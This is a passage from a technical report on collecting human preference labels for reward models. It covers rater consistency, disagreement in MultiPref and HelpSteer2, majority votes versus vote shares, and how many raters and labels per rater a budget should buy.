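Raters are less likely to copy their earlier answers after a delay. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found "slightly better" choices so unstable that they tested their models only on "much better" ones. The remaining 32% may include moves to "about the same", so the figure can't be used directly in the rule. The sample is also small, but it suggests that 15% would be a good result on subtle comparisons.

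Swapping the order of the responses provides a further check. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this after a long delay, although its raters scored how similar two responses were instead of choosing between them. They gave the same overall score on a five-point scale in 16 of 24 repeats. The study also included pairs of identical responses as an attention check, and raters gave these the top score in 46 of 48 judgments.

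*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that working conditions shift a rater's answers in a consistent direction. If every repeat came at the end of a long shift, a team could mistake the effect of tiredness for ordinary noise. Spreading repeats over different times of day would reduce that risk.

### Letting raters decline to choose

An abstain option measures α directly, and α can be large. *ResponseRank* reports that 26% of the judgments in its filtered version of MultiPref, where raters could call a tie, were ties, which it excluded from both training and testing. A forced choice would have recorded these ties as votes for one response or the other.

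Ties can also make raters look more divided than they are. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human judges comparing research ideas gave the same answer only 44% of the time, but they chose opposite winners only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one judge chose a winner and the other chose a tie.

A single "no preference" button still groups raters who find the responses equally good with raters who cannot compare them, perhaps because the prompt is too vague. Saravanan and colleagues show that a team needs separate buttons to distinguish the two groups. If the team offers these buttons on both occasions, it can also see whether the same people keep abstaining. The disagreement rule needs a small change when answers can be 0. The team then calculates τ as the average product of a rater's two answers minus the average product of answers from different raters.

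### What agreement statistics measure

Many papers report agreement as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha (unrelated to the α above). Both correct for agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction matters most for two-way choices, where chance agreement is about 50%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.118. The formula above gives almost the same value, (0.56 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.12. With the same formula, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would give 0.46.

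Comparing kappa between raters with kappa for the same rater's repeated answers shows whether a low value between raters comes from noise or lasting disagreement. When the order of responses is random, kappa on forced choices is 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement. The earlier example therefore gives 0.2 between raters and 0.7 for raters with themselves, and the difference is τ. If both values were 0.2, the problem would be noise, whereas 0.2 between raters and 0.9 for raters with themselves would point to lasting differences.

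Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), experts judged 150 Chinese paintings both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs, with ties allowed. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from pairs than from scores (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement). Some of the disagreement in the scores therefore came from how experts used the scale. A pilot should use the same question format as the main collection, or it may measure disagreement that the main collection won't have.

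### What divided raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies disagreement using the individual judgments behind two public preference datasets, whose creators had released only aggregates. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons, each judged by four raters from a pool of 189. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five raters from a pool of roughly 1,000. HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5, so *Diverging Preferences* treats a one-point gap between two responses' scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

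They called a comparison diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out cases where everyone chose a tie or had only a slight preference. By that definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more than small ones, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and defined ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new comparisons from each dataset. A comparison could have several causes, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

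| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks an ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
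| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than rater mistakes. The table makes that plausible, since people could well have settled habits about length and format. With only 50 comparisons per dataset, though, a figure such as 38% could be off by 13 points either way. The researchers also agreed only moderately with one another on the causes, with a kappa just under 0.6.

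A more serious gap is that the analysis did not include repeated judgments. Four raters can split without any lasting difference between them. If each independently chose A 90% of the time, at least one would dissent on 34% of comparisons. At 85%, this rises to 48%. The 39% for MultiPref is therefore not evidence of lasting disagreement by itself, and a split over length could still come from raters who would choose differently if asked again a week later.

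The study's results on reward models don't depend on what causes the disagreement. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on MultiPref's majority labels gave the response it favoured an average 79% chance of winning when no rater had opposed the majority, and 80% for diverging comparisons. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 67% and 66%, so the model's confidence fell but remained similar for the two groups.

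They then trained models that predict a spread of rewards for each response instead of one number. They measured how often each model ranked a diverging comparison as more divisive than one on which raters agreed. Guessing would be right half the time. Ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Models that predicted a mean and a variance reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and picked preferred responses about as accurately as ordinary models did. The improvement is small, so such a model is a poor replacement for asking several people.

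Later work has reused both datasets. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that the disagreement often falls into clusters or opposite poles, which looks more like separate camps than small variations around one opinion. But with only three to five judgments per item, chance alone will produce some apparent clusters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains on the proportion of votes instead of the majority, so a 3–1 vote becomes a target of 0.75. This target records how evenly the votes split, but it is the same whether one rater in four firmly disagrees or all four are unsure.

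Two other methods try to separate good labels from bad ones without repeats. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates a reliability score for each rater. Most of MultiPref's raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The lowest scores belonged mainly to people who had given few labels, so a team that dismissed the lowest-scoring raters would often be acting on too little data. A person with unusual but steady tastes could also look unreliable when each rater answers each comparison only once. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, 2025) partly addresses this by using raters' backgrounds to remove noisy labels while keeping differences between groups. In synthetic tests, it recovered the right answers better than traditional aggregation. However, it needs background data that match the real divisions, and two people of the same age and nationality can disagree about whether an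 answer should be long.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often lack the preferences that this report has so far assumed they have. They draw on decades of survey research, starting with a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave almost unrelated answers to the same political question when asked months apart. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, but they are concerned about unfamiliar or value-laden judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

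They looked for people who had rated the same or similar material more than once. One participant in PRISM gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 near-duplicate pairs in PRISM where the same person had rated both items, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs. The researchers also examined 44 cases in which the material was identical and the scores differed by at least that much. They judged that 57% involved content on which nobody would have a real preference, such as greetings, and that 32% were opinions formed on the spot. These percentages don't measure how common such labels are overall, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent.

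The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. One rater scored a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a rewording of it at 0. On pairs that meant the same thing, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Inconsistent raters also tended to give lower harm ratings, by 13 points on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may come partly from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent raters would also remove people with more permissive views. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

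Unstable answers can still be informative. A rater who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley-Terry model was designed to learn from that variation. Even coin tosses do limited damage. If 70% of labels favour A by 80 to 20 and the other 30% are coin tosses, A still wins 71% of the time. The difference in Bradley-Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still ranks above B.

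Ghafouri and colleagues agree that training on weak preferences is defensible, but they object that the argument for it fails when people without a preference respond to something irrelevant, such as wording or order. Suppose A leads 55 to 45 among the 70% of raters who have a view, while 70% of the other raters pick B because it is longer. A's overall share is then 47.5%, so B wins, and more labels would only make the team surer of the wrong answer. Richer statistical models could account for some of these habits, but a team would first have to know about them.

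The challenge is strongest for ratings of abstract qualities and weaker for choices between two concrete responses. A rater can move a score by 20 points without changing which response they prefer. But the 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came from choices between responses, so teams can't assume that those choices are stable. Screening raters for stability is also difficult, because Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency. The problem is especially serious for personalised reward models, which would be fitted to tastes that some users don't have.

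Repeats alone can't show whether raters disagree because they hold different values or because they read the task differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, both may answer consistently for months. Their disagreement will show up in τ, although they might agree if they shared a definition. Saravanan and colleagues also warn that τ can reflect either cause. To tell the two apart, a team has to ask raters for their reasons.

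### Steps for a pilot

With the 12,000-label budget from the earlier example, a team could spend 900 labels, or 7.5%, on a pilot like this one.

1. Draw 100 comparisons at random from the prompts and models that the main collection will cover, and recruit 30 raters from the pool that will do the work.
2. Have six raters judge each comparison, which comes to 20 comparisons per rater and 600 labels in all. Show the responses in random order and offer four answers: A, B, "equally good" and "cannot compare".
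3. Ask for a short reason with each answer. A team that wants to know whether the losing side could live with the result can also ask whether each response is acceptable, as Chua and colleagues did.
4. Several days later, have each rater judge ten of the same comparisons again, for 300 repeats. Swap the order, hide the earlier answers and mix in new comparisons so that the repeats don't stand out. The new ones can count towards the main collection.
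5. Calculate the share of abstentions, how often raters contradict themselves and how often pairs of different raters disagree. Then work out τ.
6. Compare types of prompt, such as factual questions, style and safety, because an average τ of 0.5 could come from firm camps on half the comparisons and none on the rest.

At disagreement rates like those in the example, this pilot would estimate the average τ to within about ±0.1, though the margin would be somewhat wider because the same raters recur. For a type of prompt with only 25 comparisons, the margin would be about twice as wide. That is precise enough to tell a τ near 0 from one near 0.5, but not to rank prompt types whose τ values differ slightly.

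Saravanan and colleagues look at abstentions first, since a large share of them makes the other figures harder to interpret, and check τ only if α is low. Their simulations used 0.15 as the cut-off for both. They chose this value only for the simulations, so a team should set its own based on how much harm a wrong decision would do.

| Pilot result | What probably lies behind it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
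| Many raters choose "equally good" | The responses differ too little | Allow ties in the main collection, or pair responses that differ more |
| Many raters choose "cannot compare" | The prompt lacks information, or raters lack the knowledge | Rewrite or drop the prompt, or recruit people who know the subject |
| Raters contradict themselves often and τ is low | Close calls, carelessness or no settled view | Add raters where the team needs a dependable verdict, and check attention with obvious comparisons |
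| τ is high and raters' reasons show different readings of the task | Unclear instructions | Fix the instructions and run the repeats again |
| τ is high and raters read the task the same way | Lasting differences in taste or values | Record who gave each label, and model groups or individuals if the product can use the result |
| Few abstentions and little disagreement of either kind | A shared preference | Collect one label per comparison and spend the rest on new prompts |

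## Choosing how many raters judge each comparison

After the pilot, one rater per comparison is a good starting point for the main collection of training data, as the variance formula shows.

Suppose a team has one label on each of 4,000 comparisons and can pay for 4,000 more. If it labels new comparisons, N and B both double, which halves both σ_P²/N and σ_e²/B. If a second rater judges the old comparisons instead, only B doubles, so only σ_e²/B halves. With the illustrative values, new comparisons reduce the sum of these two terms by 50%, and repeat labels reduce it by 39%. The rater term, σ_R²/m, is the same either way if the same raters do the work.

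For a fixed number of labels, K = 1 therefore gives the most precise win rate, but the gain can be small. In the earlier example with 120 raters, going from three raters per comparison to one lowered the standard error only from 1.39 to 1.36 points.

### When preparing a comparison is expensive

Counting only labels leaves out the cost of making a comparison. Somebody may have to write the prompt, remove private information from it or pay a large model to produce the responses. Let c_p be the cost of preparing one comparison and c_r the cost of one label. A comparison with K raters costs c_p + K × c_r, so a budget of C dollars buys N = C/(c_p + K × c_r) comparisons. Leaving out the rater term, which depends on m and not on K, the variance of the win rate is

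(σ_P² + σ_e²/K)/N = (c_p + K × c_r)(σ_P² + σ_e²/K)/C.

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products, and only two of them change with K. One, K × c_r × σ_P², grows as the team adds raters, while the other, c_p × σ_e²/K, shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

K* = √((c_p/c_r)(σ_e²/σ_P²)).

If preparing a comparison costs $2 and a label costs $1, the illustrative values give √(2 × 0.18/0.05), or about 2.7 raters per comparison. The table shows what $36,000 would buy at those prices.

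| Raters per comparison (K) | Comparisons (N) | Labels (B) | Standard error without the rater term, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 9,000 | 18,000 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 7,200 | 21,600 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 5,142 | 25,710 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 0.48 |

Precision is nearly the same with two to five raters per comparison, so a team doesn't need exact costs to use the formula. The choice matters even less with only 120 raters in total, because the standard error, including the rater term, is 1.36 points for K = 1 and 1.35 for K = 3.

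Since K has to be a whole number, a second rater is worth paying for once c_p/c_r exceeds 2σ_P²/σ_e². With the illustrative values, this means preparing a comparison must cost more than 56% of the price of a label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, estimates that each labelled pair cost between $0.10 and $0.70 and took a rater from ten seconds to five minutes. If all of that money went on labelling, a second rater would be justified once preparation cost more than 6 cents per comparison at the lowest label price, or 39 cents at the highest. Prompts taken from existing conversations may cost less than that to prepare, but prompts written by doctors or lawyers could cost many times more.

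Careful labelling takes longer, so preparation makes up a smaller share of the total cost. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, 29 professional raters each completed about 40 three-response comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every 12 minutes.

A repeat label can also cost more than the first, as with Llama 2, where raters wrote their own prompts. The formula still works if c_r is the price of a repeat label and c_p is the combined cost of writing the prompt and labeling it the first time, minus c_r.

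Using K* raters per comparison minimises the error in a win rate, but K* is probably too high for training data, because new comparisons also help a reward model generalise.

### When labels can be wrong

Many teams collect three or five labels per comparison and train on the majority answer because they worry that a model will learn from raters' mistakes. *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) shows when the extra labels are worth collecting.

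The method first trains a model on all the labels. It then estimates each rater's accuracy by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, which it treats as correct. Finally, it retrains the model, weighting each possible answer by its probability given the labels and the accuracy of the raters who gave them. The method needs rater identifiers and enough labels from each rater, but it works even if every example has only one label.

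Their theorem limits how much worse the trained model can be than the best model of its type. For a yes-or-no task with many examples, where every rater has the same error rate, the limit is proportional to

√K / (1 − 2β) × 1/√B,

where β is the average weight that training puts on the wrong answer. Adding raters to each example lowers β but raises √K, because the same budget then covers fewer examples. If one rater who errs 10% of the time judges each example, β is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and √K/(1 − 2β) is 1.56. The table gives this factor for other cases, and lower values are better.

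| Rater accuracy | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.56 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 82.5% | 2.37 | 2.38 | 2.59 |
| 70% | 6.25 | 4.67 | 4.34 |

Khetan and colleagues conclude that labelling each example once is the best strategy when raters are right at least 82.5% of the time. If every preference comparison had a right answer and all were equally hard, the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would imply an accuracy of 84%, just above that threshold. The 56% agreement about persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* would imply 67%, well below it.

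The threshold is only a rough guide, because the theorem gives an upper limit on the error, and the design with the lowest limit may not have the lowest error. The guarantee also requires at least about 5.9 million labels with 120 raters and 95% confidence.

The theory also assumes that a rater's chance of making a mistake doesn't depend on how hard the example is. Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so repeat labels help less than the theory suggests. In OpenAI's summarisation project, a three-rater vote raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If raters had erred independently and every comparison had been equally hard, agreement would have reached 81%.

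Khetan and colleagues simulated 100 raters labelling the ten-category image dataset CIFAR-10. Only about a fifth of the raters were always right and the rest guessed, so about 28% of labels were correct. With a fixed budget, their method still worked best with one label per image. A standard method that estimates rater accuracy from agreement alone improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five, because it needs different raters to label the same image.

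They found the same advantage for single labels on ImageNet, with 1.2 million simulated labels, and on MS-COCO, with 35,000 labels from crowdworkers. On MS-COCO, they also trained models on all of the roughly nine labels for each image. The model trained on majority votes scored 0.433 on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.451 for the model trained with their method and 0.512 for the one trained on the dataset's final, cleaned labels.

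### How 12,000 labels performed on four language tasks

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested the choice directly on text with a budget of 12,000 labels. They took datasets in which several people had labelled each example and drew labels from them to imitate three ways of spending the budget:

- one label on each of 12,000 examples
- three labels on each of 4,000 examples, with a majority vote
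- one label on each of 10,000 examples, then two more on each of the 1,000 that looked most likely to be wrong.

The tasks were to detect offensive language, decide whether one sentence follows from another, classify the sentiment of a sentence and find the answer to a question in a news article. The models were FastText, a simple model that ignores word order, and two transformers, DistilRoBERTa with 82 million parameters and DeBERTa-XLarge with 750 million. FastText can't do the question-answering task. Each score in the table averages three runs, and higher is better. For relabelling, the table shows the most consistent of the four selection methods, which picks the examples with the largest training penalty.

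| Task | Model | 12,000 × 1 | 4,000 × 3 | 10,000 × 1, then 1,000 relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | FastText | 77.0 | 76.2 | 77.7 |
| Offensive language | DistilRoBERTa | 81.4 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Offensive language | DeBERTa-XLarge | 86.0 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| Sentence inference | FastText | 40.1 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Sentence inference | DistilRoBERTa | 48.5 | 46.2 | 48.9 |
| Sentence inference | DeBERTa-XLarge | 87.4 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
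| Sentiment | FastText | 54.0 | 52.4 | 55.6 |
| Sentiment | DistilRoBERTa | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.4 |
| Sentiment | DeBERTa-XLarge | 72.7 | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| Question answering | DistilRoBERTa | 6.90 | 5.89 | 6.95 |
| Question answering | DeBERTa-XLarge | 50.3 | 47.9 | 51.5 |

Single labels beat the majority vote in all 11 cases, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 0.5 points for offensive language and sentence inference, 1.5 for sentiment and 4.5 for question answering. The individual differences for sentiment and question answering could therefore be due to chance, but the consistent direction across all 11 cases is good evidence that single labels do better.

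Chen and colleagues also trained on 12,000 examples with the datasets' final labels, which would have required at least 36,000 individual labels. Averaged over the models, this improved on single labels by only 0.5 points for offensive language, 0.9 for sentence inference, 0.7 for sentiment and 1.5 for question answering. Cleaner labels helped, but a team that triples K on a fixed budget can label only a third as many examples.

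Targeted relabelling beat single labels in 10 of the 11 cases, though usually by less than a point. When the researchers relabelled 1,000 random examples instead, DistilRoBERTa did worse on all four tasks than with 12,000 single labels. On the sentiment task, 57% of the labels chosen for their large penalties disagreed with the dataset's final label. Relabelling 2,000 of 8,000 examples worked better on that task than relabelling 1,000 of 10,000.

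Some of that gain is available without any repeat labels. One method estimates how often raters confuse one answer with another. Using 12,000 single labels, it scored slightly higher than targeted relabelling on offensive language and sentence inference, averaged over the models. It did worse on sentiment, and it can't handle question answering because it needs a fixed list of answers. Later methods for choosing which comparisons to relabel use signals besides the training penalty.

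Khetan et al. and Chen et al. both assumed that their tasks had correct answers. This assumption is reasonable when raters judge whether a photo contains a dog, more doubtful when they judge whether a sentence is offensive, and wrong when they have lasting differences in taste.

### What a majority vote does when people differ

Suppose 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B. A single rater picks B 30% of the time, and a majority vote of three or five raters favors B less often.

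| Split of opinion | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10 | 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 70–30 | 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| 55–45 | 45% | 43% | 41% | 38% |

The table shows how often the vote picks the less popular response. Adding raters quickly reduces this error on lopsided comparisons, but a single rater usually picks the more popular response on those anyway. Extra raters help little on close comparisons. With five raters and a 55–45 split, the vote still picks the less popular response 41% of the time.

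If most people prefer response A to response B, a label for B is an error only when the labels are meant to identify the majority's preference. If they are meant to reflect everyone's preferences, a majority vote discards accurate labels.

A majority vote also makes opinion look more one-sided than it is. Suppose raters split 70–30 in favor of A on each of many comparisons. A reward model trained on single labels predicts that A wins 70% of the time, a score difference of 0.85. Trained on majority labels, it predicts 78% with three raters, a difference of 1.29, and 84% with five, a difference of 1.64. A still ranks above B, but the reward model now gives the language model a larger bonus for choosing A.

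The reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on MultiPref show this effect. On comparisons that most raters called a tie, the model trained on majority labels gave the response it favoured a 66% chance of winning, compared with 58% for the model trained on every label. For HelpSteer2, the figures were 67% and 63%.

*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) explains the effect mathematically for a classifier that scores each example as a weighted sum of its features and turns the score into a probability. Training on majority votes makes the scores too large by a factor that grows with √K, so the model becomes more overconfident as K increases. If the assumed probability curve is right, training on all the labels gives scores of the correct size.

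Majority voting also wastes information. With K raters per example, the vote nearly always comes out the same way unless opinion is within roughly 1/√K of an even split, so the model learns little from votes on other examples. Cheng and colleagues keep the number of examples fixed and add raters. With a fixed budget, adding raters also means fewer examples. This table combines the two effects.

| Training labels | Variance if the probability curve is right | Variance if the probability curve is wrong |
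|---|---|---|
| Every label | Does not depend on K | Grows in proportion to K |
| Majority vote | Grows in proportion to √K | Grows in proportion to √K |

"Variance" here means the variance of the direction of the classifier's weights, which determines the answer it picks. The rates are approximations for large K, but on a fixed budget none of the four cases favours repeat labels. If a team already has several labels per example, using every label works better when the model's probability curve is right, but majority votes are safer when the curve is badly wrong. Majority votes also lose little when the label probabilities for most examples are close to 50%.

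With the wrong curve, the variance from using every label has the form (a + b/K)/N, where a measures the error in the curve and b measures the noise in the labels. The win-rate formula has the same form, with σ_P² in place of a and σ_e² in place of b. In both formulas, adding raters per example reduces only the second term, while adding examples reduces both.

The theory assumes that all raters share one underlying classifier and differ only in how noisily they apply it, so it doesn't cover groups of raters with opposite tastes. The team can still use those groups' labels to estimate what share of people prefer each response, if it keeps the minority votes.

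### Training on vote shares

A team that has several labels per comparison can train on the vote share instead of the winner. If q is the share of raters who chose A and p is the reward model's probability for A, the penalty is

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

A two-to-one vote therefore pulls p towards ⅔, whereas a majority label would pull it towards 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* calculates shares for MultiPref by counting "slightly better" and "clearly better" as one vote each and a tie as half a vote for each side, so the share reflects how many people preferred a response but not how strongly.

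The penalty for a vote share equals the average of the ordinary penalties for the separate labels, so vote shares contain no information beyond the labels. The objectives differ only in that separate labels give more weight to comparisons with more raters, such as those in HelpSteer2 that had five raters instead of three. With one rater per comparison (K = 1), the vote share q is always 0 or 1 and the method becomes ordinary training.

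The training procedure can still make a difference. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compared training on vote shares with two ways of training on individual votes, using CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with many human labels per picture. One method cycled through the recorded votes, and the other drew one vote per image at the start of each pass through the data. With only a few votes per image, both beat training on vote shares. With the full set of votes, all three did equally well. The paper recommends cycling through the votes when the raw counts are available, which is another reason to store them.

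The vote share from three raters is a poor estimate of how opinion divides on one comparison. If the population splits 70–30, all three raters agree 37% of the time, making the comparison look unanimous. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that the distribution of votes describes people's judgements of an item far better than any one vote does. That is true for a single item, but with a fixed budget, collecting more votes on it leaves fewer for other items.

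Tests on other tasks suggest that keeping minority votes can help, though they don't include a single-label design with the same total number of labels. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) compares training on vote shares with training on majority labels for detecting arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. The model trained on vote shares found 70.6% of the implicit cases, compared with 60.8% for the model trained on majority labels. Raters disagreed most on these cases, and most raters had often labeled them as containing no such argument. But the two models also used different training objectives, so the vote shares may not explain the whole gain.

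*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, found less benefit from training on vote shares or individual raters' labels. Such training changed which comments the model got right more than it improved overall agreement with the raters. The models trained on vote shares were only slightly better than a simple word-frequency baseline at telling disputed comments from undisputed ones.

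### Recovering a split of opinion from single labels

One label gives almost no information about how opinion divides on a comparison, but pooling labels from many similar comparisons can reveal the split. Suppose 100 comparisons each offer a short and a long answer to a simple factual question, and in each comparison 70% of people prefer the short answer. Collecting one label per comparison estimates that share with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points, the same as asking 100 people about one comparison, and covers 100 prompts instead of one.

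*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a theoretical basis for this kind of pooling. The Bradley-Terry model was originally used to rank competitors who met repeatedly, as they do in Chatbot Arena, where 130 models averaged more than 26,000 comparisons each. But in a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate score for every response.

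A reward model avoids this problem by calculating scores from a numerical representation of the prompt and response, so similar texts get similar scores. Sun and colleagues prove that its predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, even if each comparison gets only one label. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly with the representation, that there is a limit on how many comparisons are nearly unanimous, and that training finds a solution close to the best one available.

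The theorem shows that one label per comparison can be enough, but it doesn't establish how many comparisons a team needs. The guarantee weakens quickly as the representation gains dimensions. For a fairly smooth reward and 100 dimensions, doubling the number of comparisons can reduce the main term in the error bound by less than 3%. This is a worst-case bound, and reward models often do much better, so the figure is no reason to expect failure.

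Pooling fails when the representation misses whatever divides people. If 1,000 comparisons look alike to the reward model and 70% of their single labels favour A, opinion may split 70–30 on every comparison, or everyone may prefer A on 700 of them and B on the other 300 for a reason the model can't detect. Single labels look the same in both cases, but two raters per comparison would disagree 42% of the time in the first case and never in the second. A team that needs to know which of its prompts are controversial therefore needs more than one rater on some comparisons, but not on all of them.

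Sun and colleagues also show that accuracy depends on the responses as well as the rater. In their model, a rater is more likely to choose the better response when the two differ more in quality. For one set of values, 67.5% of labels are correct. Doubling the typical difference in quality raises this to 77.8%, while a majority vote of three raters would reach at most about 75% and require three times as many labels. However, a reward model learns little about fine distinctions from comparisons with an obvious winner.

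### Tests on reward models

It is hard to find experiments that vary K for a reward model or DPO while holding the number of human labels fixed, even among papers from 2025 and 2026. The case for collecting one label per preference comparison rests mainly on theory and on experiments with other kinds of data.

The closest study is by Zhang and colleagues, who trained Bradley-Terry reward models on the same comparisons in two ways. On 500 held-out comparisons per dataset, they measured how often each model gave a higher score to the response a rater had chosen.

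| Training labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label for each comparison | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Every individual label | 64.8% | 67.8% |

The majority labels did slightly better, but gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 points on 500 comparisons could easily be due to chance. Both methods also needed several raters per comparison, so the experiment only compared ways to use repeat labels and didn't test whether the same money would have been better spent on new comparisons.

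Sun and colleagues used existing reward models to simulate raters. In their main experiments, they tested 5,000 to 40,000 labels at one level of accuracy, then tested error rates from 5% to 38% with 40,000 labels. Bradley-Terry models did better than simpler classifiers, which learned whether each response had won or lost, when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but high error rates hurt the Bradley-Terry models more. A team with noisy labels can therefore try a different training method before paying for more raters. However, the simulated raters all shared one set of preferences, so the results cannot show what happens when people disagree.

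*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a study of search engines, comes closer to a comparison under a fixed budget. For the same number of positive labels, labelling more queries with few relevant passages each gave better rankings than labelling more passages for fewer queries. The study varied the number of passages per query, not the number of raters per passage, so the result supports broad coverage but doesn't test K itself.

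However, adding comparisons to widen coverage helps less if many of them are redundant or badly labelled. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that 290,000 carefully selected pairs, 1.8% of an earlier 16-million-pair mixture, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion. This result concerns selecting pairs, which is a different remedy from having several raters judge each one.

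Researchers could run the missing test on an existing dataset, MultiPref. A budget of 10,000 labels could cover about 10,000 of its comparisons once, 5,000 twice or 2,500 four times. Training the same reward model on each version, with both majority and individual labels, would show how much it helps to cover more comparisons. The test set should keep all four labels on each comparison, to check whether the model predicts both the winner and how raters split.

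Until someone runs that test, one label per comparison is the best default for training a single policy, as long as the team records who gave each label. Two or three raters make sense when comparisons are expensive to prepare or when labels in the pilot are very noisy on questions that have a right answer. *Cheems* used two independent raters for its benchmark and had them settle disagreements by discussing the written guidelines instead of their personal views. That procedure suits a team that wants raters to apply its standard, but it would erase the differences a team studying public opinion wants to measure.

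## Choosing how many labels to take from each rater

A team learns more about a population from ten people who give one label each than from one person who gives ten. Someone who likes short answers tends to favour them on every prompt, so that person's tenth label partly repeats information from the first nine. But recruiting each new rater costs money, and a team that wants to know what a particular person likes has to ask that person more than once.

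### How much labels from one person overlap

In the win-rate formula, σ_R²/m + σ_e²/B is the part of the variance that comes from the raters and their individual choices. Because m = B/n, it equals

((σ_R² + σ_e²)/B) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ = σ_R²/(σ_R² + σ_e²).

The first factor is the variance if every label came from a different person. The second is how many times larger the variance becomes when each person gives n labels, which survey statisticians call the design effect. With the illustrative values, ρ is 0.02/0.20 = 0.1. The table applies the formula to 10,000 labels.

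| Raters (m) | Labels per rater (n) | Rater-related variance, relative to 10,000 raters | Equivalent number of labels from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 5,263 |
| 100 | 100 | 10.9 | 917 |
| 20 | 500 | 50.9 | 196 |

Asking the same 100 people for more labels would hardly help. At 100 labels each, they already give as precise an estimate as 917 labels from different people, and more labels could never raise that number above 100/ρ = 1,000. Even a weak correlation matters when each person gives many labels. If ρ were only 0.01, taking 100 labels per rater would still nearly double the variance compared with taking the same number of labels from different people.

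### When recruiting a rater costs money

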